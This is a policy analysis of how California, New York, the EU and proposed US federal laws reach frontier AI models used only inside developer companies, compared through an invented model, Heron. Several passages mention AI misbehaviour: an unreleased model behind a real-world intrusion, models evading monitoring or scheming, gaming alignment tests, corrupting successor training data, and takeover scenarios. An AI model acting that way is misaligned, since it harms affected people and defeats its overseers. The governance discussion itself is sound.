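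The disclosure does not exempt Anthropic from the law entirely, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Mythos and Fable are above it, and that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times the threshold. These guesses may be unreliable, since the same commenter had earlier estimated that pretraining alone for the Opus 4 models took three times the threshold.

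A covered company's duties apply only to its frontier models. If a Claude model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 does not require Anthropic to include it in the summaries, publish a transparency report about it or report incidents it causes. The whistleblower provisions, however, also protect reports about a covered company's smaller models.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* predicted this problem, warning that a fixed threshold would miss new models that were just as powerful but took less computation to train. It cited an estimate that training efficiency doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, reaching a given capability would take a tenth of the computation after about four and a half years. In June 2026, only nine months after Newsom signed the law, Anthropic began recommending a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the present one.

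McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also wants rules to depend partly on what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but a company can plan its use of computing power in advance and may discover what a model can do only after training it.

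California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department considered only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure. It must still assess recent evidence, so it could take the disclosure into account. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. They cannot at present, because developers keep the relevant figures secret and outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's. The department can only advise, and the Legislature would have to pass any change.

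### What is known about compliance

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers can submit their summaries. A developer covered since January and reporting every three months should have sent at least three by December. Because the summaries are confidential, the public cannot tell whether any company has done so. From 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised incident totals, but the law does not require it to cover the summaries.

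The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been more visible. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also calls the company a public nuisance. That old legal doctrine does not depend on how much computation was used to train a model, so it may cover conduct that SB 53 does not.

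*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government bodies the power to verify what companies say. For internal use, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives Cal OES no explicit power to demand the assessments behind a company's summary or to inspect a model, although the Attorney General can use a subpoena in an investigation. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

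In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed laws on certifying independent organisations to review AI models and on regulating AI auditors (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced further recommendations on 18 November, including independent testing during training and development as well as deployment, broader incident reporting, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Testing during development would allow oversight to begin before a model is released. OpenAI had also asked the state in August to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

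### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out. The two laws differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and registration.

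| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
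| Registration with the state | Not required | Required for large developers |
| Public access to incident reports | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |

New York's ordinary reporting deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but its definition of a critical safety incident also focuses on death, injury and catastrophe. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might therefore go unreported in both states. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports higher penalties for repeated violations, but these are still small for companies of this size.

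New York is still building the institutions to enforce its law. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Registration opened on 10 November, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would let more officials compare what a company tells each state, but it would not inform the public.

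Registration may show which companies consider themselves covered, a question California's law leaves open. Chip Dispatch expects both OpenAI and Anthropic to register. If Anthropic does, it will probably be because at least one of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations, though a company might also register as a precaution.

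## EU rules and proposed US laws: does internal use count?

California's SB 53 mentions internal use explicitly, but the European Union's AI Act does not. Whether the Act covers a model that a company never releases depends on a few definitions adapted from product safety law. The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those "with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the EU's rules could reach many models that SB 53 misses. The European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules since 2 August 2026.

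### When the AI Act begins to apply

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as a user interface. The Act covers a company that places a general-purpose model or an AI system on the EU market, or puts a system into service in the EU.

"Placing on the market" means making a product available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays for it. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, to someone else or "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its Dublin office an internal AI system therefore seems to put that system into service, even if no customer uses it.

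The EU AI Act duties that matter most here, such as assessing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents, apply to models, and for models the Act mentions only placing on the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, confirms that these duties begin when a model is placed on the market. On the most natural reading, a company that never offers a model to outsiders has not placed it on the market, so the duties do not begin.

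In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, an analysis from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act covers most internal use anyway. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model can do little research without tools, computing power and access to the company's code, and once it has these it is part of a system. The Act's duties would then begin when staff in the EU start using the system. Pistillo adds that, perversely, the natural reading would apply the Act to a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not to its most capable ones.

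This argument's weak point is that it depends on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to override them, a rule that Pistillo invokes against a different recital. A developer's lawyers could reply that lawmakers deliberately included "putting into service" for systems and omitted it for models. Pistillo's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but nobody can be confident that a court would adopt it.

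### Internal processes and research

Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the next sentence, however, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The European Commission has not explained this exception consistently. An early set of answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk, so frontier developers could not rely on it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are less clear. They give internal use as an example of placing a model on the market, but only if the internal process is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU.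 The example does not mention systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Even so, "essential" could be read broadly. AI writes most of Google's production code, and a company in that position would struggle to argue that its internal coding models aren't essential to what it sells. It is less clear whether a model used only to test ideas for a future model would count.

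Developers might instead argue that systems that automate AI research fall under the exemption for models and systems made and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". But the Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and a system that does product-oriented research is not exempt once it is in use. Because the Act defines neither term, Pistillo borrows definitions from the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train with a deliberate flaw, to study that flaw, would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's training methods would not.

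Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect. Some scientific projects are enormous, like the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Even if a court defines science broadly, the word "sole" is a problem for most developers, because a model that also does office work or is later put on sale has more than one purpose. Safe Superintelligence might have a better claim than most if it uses its earlier models only for research, although that research is meant to lead to a product.

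The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or a system enters service, but it does not define where testing ends and use begins. According to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might include letting a model act on live websites.

The table applies these rules to Heron, the invented model, assuming that its training took more than 10^25 operations.

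| What the developer does with Heron | Do the duties for models apply? |
|---|---|
| Trains it and tests it in a closed environment | Mostly not yet, though the developer may have to notify the Commission |
| Has it screen job applicants in Paris | Yes, because this affects people's rights |
| Lets its Dublin office use it to build a chatbot sold in Europe | Probably, if Heron is essential to the chatbot |
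| Lets its Dublin office use it only to develop its successor | Disputed: yes according to Pistillo and the Commission's early answers, no on the most natural reading |
| Lets only its California staff use it, and no results reach the EU | Probably not |
| Trains a small copy only to study how it works inside | Probably not, because this is scientific research |

A company could therefore avoid much of the uncertainty by keeping an internal model away from its European staff. But Pistillo points out that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so the company would have to keep the model's research results out of its European offices too.

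### What the Commission learns before release

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, because they plan their computing use in advance. In the notice, the developer must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how it calculated the figure. It does not have to describe what the model can do unless it wants to argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

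If Heron's developer plans to sell it in Europe, the European Commission could learn of the model months before California, which in the earlier example learns of it only after 61 to 90 days of internal use. But the Commission's answers to common questions about the guidelines describe a duty to notify it of models "to be placed on the EU market", which may not cover a model that the company plans to keep to itself. Under that wording, notification depends on the company's intentions, which officials cannot observe. The company's account of its plans may also change, as OpenAI's did for the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

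Another passage in the guidelines may bring some unreleased models under the Act. The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. So a version without safeguards that only staff use is legally the same model as the restricted version on sale, and the company must assess the risks of both. If OpenAI had built its unreleased model from the same pre-training run as a commercial product, the duty to report serious incidents could have applied to the unreleased model too. A company could avoid this rule by training its internal models from scratch, but that would cost much more.

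Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to Pistillo, its safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. When they put a model on the market, they must report how they have used it, including to develop other models. They must also outline how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. Officials could therefore learn something about an internal model from the report on a public one. A model kept inside the company does not require its own report, so officials would mostly have to rely on the company's general safety framework.

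The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But large fines are less effective at encouraging reporting if companies can plausibly argue that they had no duty to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby code. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach. The article suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

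### The FRONTIER Act and the word "deploy"

The most detailed US federal proposal of 2026 is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It began as part of their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages.

The earlier draft resembles California's law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would require developers to publish frameworks that cover decisions about internal use, but to report on a particular model only when they deploy it. The FRONTIER Act goes further. It would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep.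 Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports.

The bill counts a developer as large if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. SB 53 requires revenue of $500 million, so the federal bill would cover more companies that spend heavily but sell little, though it would still exempt a company that sells nothing. It also keeps California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold, but the summary includes no power to lower it. That is a serious flaw if training keeps getting more efficient, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than the threshold.

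The bill's definition of a critical safety incident looks broader than California's. In the summary, the definition includes loss of control over a model and doesn't mention death or injury. The Hugging Face intrusion might therefore have qualified if the models involved were above the compute threshold.

A developer would also have to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" probably means external release here, because another section of the FRONTIER Act lets the government restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model, and courts usually assume that each item in such a list adds something. If so, Heron's developer could use Heron internally for months, or indefinitely, without publishing a report. Apollo Research's 2025 review of more than 20 legal texts found that lawyers could often read "deploy" to include internal use,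 which would make the report due when staff started using Heron. That reading is more useful for laws that do not mention internal use.

The EU's AI Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, so a developer whose European staff use an internal system easily fits the definition. But this helps regulators little, because most of the Act's duties for deployers concern high-risk uses such as hiring. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of EU amendments in force since July, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

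### What officials could do under the FRONTIER Act

The power to restrict internal use is the bill's most important difference from SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's use, even inside the company, after making a written finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

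The Secretary could use this power only after learning about the model. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. METR had no such right or duty at Anthropic, which could decline its requests. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that other large developers would need only an audit of whether they followed their chosen framework, not whether it was good enough.

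A verification organisation might still struggle to judge a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI depended on methods that did not yet exist. Verification organisations under the FRONTIER Act would face the same difficulty, and the developers they assessed would also be their clients. The bill would at least require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, to report every year on their independence.

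In exchange for these federal powers, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since they are not among the barred subjects.

### Other proposals in Congress

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters article, reports that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. If that power covered only release, it could make secret internal use more common. If officials blocked Heron's release, its developer could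 keep using it for research, while the public would lose its best chance to examine it. Klobuchar wants developers to test their models with government experts, which would help if the testing began before staff used them.

Four other senators, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, announced a disclosure bill on 24 September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which mainly protects consumers and competition, would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC has long sued companies over false statements, but it has much less experience judging whether a model is dangerous. It would therefore help more against a company that lied about a model than against one that truthfully reported something alarming.

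On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists provisions for safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Maloy said companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use", a phrase that fits a public release better than internal use by a few hundred staff. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this proposal would let states adopt stricter rules, so California could keep its quarterly summaries even if federal law did not require them.

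The table compares the four proposals that would do more than require disclosure.

| Proposal | What triggers disclosure or review | Who would be told | What officials could do | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Deployment, critical incidents, and catastrophic risks, including from internal use | The Commerce Department and participating state attorneys general; the public at deployment | Suspend development, deployment or internal use | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incidents | Introduced in the House in July |
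| Great American AI Act | Deployment and critical incidents | The public at deployment; federal officials after incidents | Oversee independent auditors | Sets a single standard for development, but largely leaves use to the states | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Release of an advanced model | Government testers, if Klobuchar's condition succeeds | Block a release, subject to challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws | No published text by 14 September |
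| SAFE AI Act | Incidents, and probably wide use | The federal government | Stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Leaves states free to go further | Outline published in November |

The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes how the draft act divides powers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would run the act's audit system.

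### What the federal government may already know

The US government once had a legal right to know about unreleased models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests, whether or not they planned to release the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

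In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to major new models before and after their public release. Anthropic also let government organisations test Mythos Preview before it announced the model. These arrangements give officials early notice of models that companies plan to release, but a company could honour an agreement about such models without disclosing one it intended to keep for internal use.

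By 2026 officials were intervening in releases as well as testing models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The group campaigns for AI regulation and has an interest in making current practice look arbitrary, but the export control order that made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos-class models in June shows the government is willing to intervene. Officials who block releases must know about at least some models before the public does, but they may not know about models that companies never try to release, or what staff use those models for.

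A voluntary or classified arrangement could cover models used internally, but the company would inform only the executive branch, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The FRONTIER Act would partly change this by requiring federal officials to send Congress every emergency order they issue under the Act. Those orders would be the only way for them to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe.

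## Proposals to reveal or limit internal use

The FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a company's internal use of a model, but only once a catastrophe looked imminent. Four other proposals would take effect earlier. Those from Apollo Research and METR mainly aim to let more people know about internal models, while those from Jacob Brinton, a writer on the forum LessWrong, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would restrict how companies use new models to build better ones. A company could disclose everything about a model and still use it however it liked, or obey strict limits on a model it had kept secret.

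Heron, the invented model, can be used to compare the four proposals. Suppose its developer finishes training it on 31 December and gives it to 50 researchers the next morning. They use it to speed up their research for five months before the public first hears of it, when it goes on sale on 1 June. Their main project is Heron's successor, which would take them 480 days without AI. The company's previous model doubles their speed and Heron quadruples it, so with Heron they finish the successor in 120 days, on 30 April, a month before the public hears of Heron.

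### Telling more people about a model

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues recommended that companies write a system card before they use a model internally, instead of waiting for its release. The card would cover the model's capabilities, test results and safety measures, and the company would share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Before using the model, the company would also test it for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

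Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies inside the company, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, to supervise decisions about internal use. These bodies would use technical monitoring and human review to enforce rules on who may use which model and under what conditions. The proposal draws on the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which also limit access inside an organisation and require it to share safety information with selected outsiders. Stix and colleagues suggest governments could offer companies energy and better security in exchange for this openness.

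Officials would have Heron's card by the end of December, four months before the successor was ready. They could ask questions or offer to test the model. But Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, so officials would need some other legal power to stop anything. The board could act immediately, for example by forbidding Heron to start training runs without a person's approval. But a chief executive who chose the board's members could probably get around it.

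The developer could also comply with this proposal while hiding information that officials need. A card written in December describes Heron as the company tested it. If the researchers let Heron work unsupervised for days at a time from February onwards, the card would still be accurate, but officials could no longer use it to judge the danger. To prevent this, the company would have to update the card whenever it gave the model new permissions.

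METR has proposed telling the public more about loss of control, the danger that people become unable to correct an AI or switch it off. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR thinks developers should share more about how they train their models and what their internal models can do, even if they never release those models. Some of this information could go to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

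How much this would change for Heron depends on how often reports are published. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators working inside companies publish reports at least quarterly. If Heron's developer reported that often, the first report would arrive at the end of March, after the researchers had finished three-quarters of the work on the successor. Outside researchers could then dispute the company's view of the risks, and if the report was public, legislators could call witnesses. An intermediary might be able to do much less. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, though it removed nothing.

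METR acknowledges that its proposal could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. Heron's developer, for example, might never test whether the model can evade monitoring, and then truthfully report that it has seen no sign of evasion. Apollo's proposal would help by making the company test for scheming before the researchers started.

Another disadvantage of sending everything to one trusted reader, such as an auditor, is that the reader has no agreed standard for judging the results of alignment tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to pass such tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that researchers can work out what the standards should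 be.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, goes furthest. It proposes that the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly and let each other see all AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that everyone could see roughly anything one AI researcher could see, and anyone could run the same experiments. Under this plan, Heron's developer could not keep it secret for a day. But the plan depends on an agreement with China. Without one, a country that published all its research would give its methods to a rival that was still racing.

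### Releasing a model before using it for research

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* proposes a much simpler rule, under which companies may use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Brinton concedes that this would not slow progress enough by itself, but argues that the rule is clear, would not cost companies too much revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

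Under this rule, Heron's developer could release the model early or make its researchers wait until June. Either way, the public would get Heron no later than the researchers did. Customers, journalists and rival companies could test it, and legislators could ask specific questions about it. A government would still have to enforce the rule, and it would need to see the company's records to know which models the researchers were using.

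The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes a stricter version in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). He wants a model to be in public use for at least 90 days before the company uses it to help build its successor. This would give people time to find problems that the company had missed.

Patel would let companies add safeguards to the public version, and even make it refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. For example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for research as long as Fable was available to the public. This is a sensible precaution, but it would make the rule easier to evade. Heron's developer could sell a version that refused all AI research, at a high price and with tight usage limits, while the 50 researchers worked with the full model. People would know that Heron existed but could not find out how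 much it was speeding up the company's research.

Both versions also permit other uses, so an executive could start using Heron for propaganda or political strategy on 1 January without breaking either rule.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), proposes a rule that more directly targets the imbalance of power. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard reasons that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But another company could use the model to build a better one and become the new leader, so the rule would probably spread power more widely without stopping the race. Howard might not mind, since he does not want to slow AI progress and offers the rule to those who claim they do.

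### A speed limit on recursive self-improvement

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei emphasised disclosure, explaining that Anthropic had supported laws like SB 53 because the evidence they produced could later help lawmakers target the most serious risks. By September he wanted companies to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that prevention needed time to keep up with what models could do.

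*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which followed on 30 November, lists five principles for legislation. Three of these (risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators) would mostly produce information about models. The other two, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a slower pace for frontier development as a whole, would restrict what companies do. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

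One form of speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel describes a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and perhaps much longer later.

The wait would cost Heron's developer less time than it appears to, because the researchers could keep working with the previous model. In 60 days at double speed, they would do 120 of the 480 days' work. Heron would help with the remaining 360, which would take another 90 days. The successor would be ready after 150 days instead of 120, so a 60-day wait would delay it by only 30 days. In general,

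delay = length of the wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

where the speeds are those at which researchers work with the old and new models, provided the wait ends before they finish the successor. A 90-day wait would cost 45 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is already trying would cost a week. The delay is longest when the new model is a great improvement, which is also when people most need time to examine it. The wait also caps how often the cycle can repeat. If every model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about six such steps a year, however fast the models worked.

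A waiting period would not by itself reveal Heron to outsiders. They would have to learn about it from risk assessments, auditors or embedded evaluators, and a regulator would need that information to enforce the wait. Even evaluators with access similar to an ordinary employee's might not hear of Heron, because only 50 employees know about it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

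The developer could also exploit the definition of a new model. It might describe Heron as an update to the previous model, whose wait was already over, or count the 60 days from an early version saved during training. It could also train the previous model on Heron's answers and use that model for research instead. A law would need to cover all three tactics, and inspectors would need access to training records to tell whether a company was obeying it.

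A limit could instead depend on how fast capabilities improve. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a company should estimate how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster. This would make it harder to gain an advantage by relabelling models, but the company would have to measure its progress honestly. Forethought allows an exception if the limit would make the company fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Almost any company in a close race could be tempted to claim that exception, so an independent body would have to decide when it applied.

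Congress may be more receptive to Amodei's principles in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. But Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House could still be unreceptive to AI legislation.

### The same five months under each proposal

The table assumes that the developer obeys each rule and keeps to its planned release date of 1 June.

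| Proposal | Who newly hears of Heron before 1 June | When Heron can help build its successor | When the successor is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 1 January | 30 April |
| Apollo's system card and oversight bodies | Cleared staff and government agencies, in December | 1 January, if the board agrees | 30 April |
| METR's disclosure, with quarterly reports | Officials, researchers or intermediaries, at the end of March; the public too if the reports are public | 1 January | 30 April |
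| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Nobody because of the wait; auditors and evaluators if their access covers Heron | 2 March to 1 April | 30 May to 14 June |
| Brinton's rule | Nobody | 1 June | Mid-July |
| Patel's version of Brinton's rule | Nobody | 30 August | 28 August |

Under Patel's version, the researchers would finish the successor with the old model before they were allowed to use Heron on it, so the company would have a strong incentive to release Heron early. If it could do so safely on 1 January, the successor would be ready in mid-June, more than five months after the public got Heron. In that case, Brinton's rule would cause no delay, though it would end the secrecy.

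Apollo's and METR's proposals would delay the successor only if somebody acted on the information. Apollo's proposed board could act, but most outsiders would need a law that let them intervene. A waiting period would slow down a company that obeyed it, even if no official was paying attention. With a 60-day wait, though, the successor would still be ready two days before the public heard of Heron. The wait would be more useful if evaluators examined Heron during those 60 days and could ask a regulator to extend the wait.

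### Rivals, thieves and confidential disclosure

Companies object that disclosure helps their competitors. White made this argument to Parliament when Anthropic refused to hand over METR's full report. The objection is much stronger against some of the four proposals than others. Apollo's system card would not go to any competitor, and METR's option of using intermediaries partly addresses the same worry. Brinton's rule, however, would let competitors buy Heron, use it in their own research and train their models on its answers. Patel's safeguards would prevent some of this, though customers often find ways around a model's refusals.

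Brinton thinks secrecy intensifies the race unnecessarily, because companies that can't see a rival's best model may assume the worst and hurry. That is plausible, but a public demonstration that Heron quadruples the speed of research could alarm them just as much. Disclosure would do less harm if companies described what a model can do and how they control it, but not how they trained it, which would help competitors build their own.

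Theft is a better reason for caution, as METR conceded in January 2025. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks people invoke this danger too readily. His *Principles for the AGI Race* argues that the possibility of leaks to enemies should not settle every argument, and that anyone who relies on it should at least describe a specific threat based on active intelligence. He also suggests asking about hypothetical situations before they arise. A legislator could have asked Heron's developer in the autumn what it would do with a model that made research four times as fast. The company could have answered without revealing whether it had one, and legislators could later have held it to its answer.

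Confidential disclosure to a government answers both objections reasonably well. Officials don't build competing models, and a short card reveals much less than the weights or the training code. But if only the executive branch reads the card, a few officials and a few executives may end up sharing the secret, as they do in *AI 2027*. Sending the card to a legislative committee as well would reduce this danger. The company could also publish only the date of each card, which would tell the public that a new model was in use. Confidential disclosure still does not solve Cotra's problem, because officials would have no settled science for interpreting the results.

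### Whether the strongest models should stay inside companies

Some people would make the release lag permanent. According to Mills, one solution they see is to keep the most capable models inside the leading companies, which would offer outsiders products for science, mathematics or business instead. This would make it harder for a criminal to get help with a biological weapon. It would also give a few companies exclusive access to the best AI, which is the starting point for the takeovers that Forethought and the AI Futures Project describe.

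Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and extends to its own use of models. The incidents of 2026 support this, since OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. But the statement doesn't commit Anthropic to telling anyone about its internal models.

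Patel goes further and argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. He compares keeping it for research to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it is too dangerous to take to the park. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a weapon, they probably cannot catch it corrupting the next model's training data. In his view, the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model do AI research.

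This is convincing if the danger comes from the model's own goals, but less so if it comes from users. Among millions of customers, some will try thousands of prompts to get help with a weapon, whereas a company can vet and monitor 50 researchers. When Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models in the autumn, it blamed the classifiers that detect misuse. A problem with those classifiers is a good reason to keep a model from the public, but it doesn't by itself prove that researchers can't use the model safely. Conversely, a model that is safe for customers may be dangerous inside the company, where it can change training code.

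Brinton's rule could therefore lead companies to release dangerous models. Waiting until June would delay the successor to Heron by about 76 days, so the developer might persuade itself that the safeguards were ready in February. Patel replies that companies should take the time they need to build safeguards and make sure their models are honest. But they would still feel pressure to hurry, so someone outside the company would have to judge whether a model was ready.

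Patel expects companies to hold models back for longer if there is no rule against it. Preparing a release takes work that doesn't advance the company's research, such as teaching a model to design slides, building user interfaces and arranging secure access through cloud companies. Companies may also fear that each new model that threatens more jobs will provoke the public or the government, a reaction they can avoid by keeping their research private. If Patel is right, a rule that relies on public release will become both more useful and more expensive for companies to follow.

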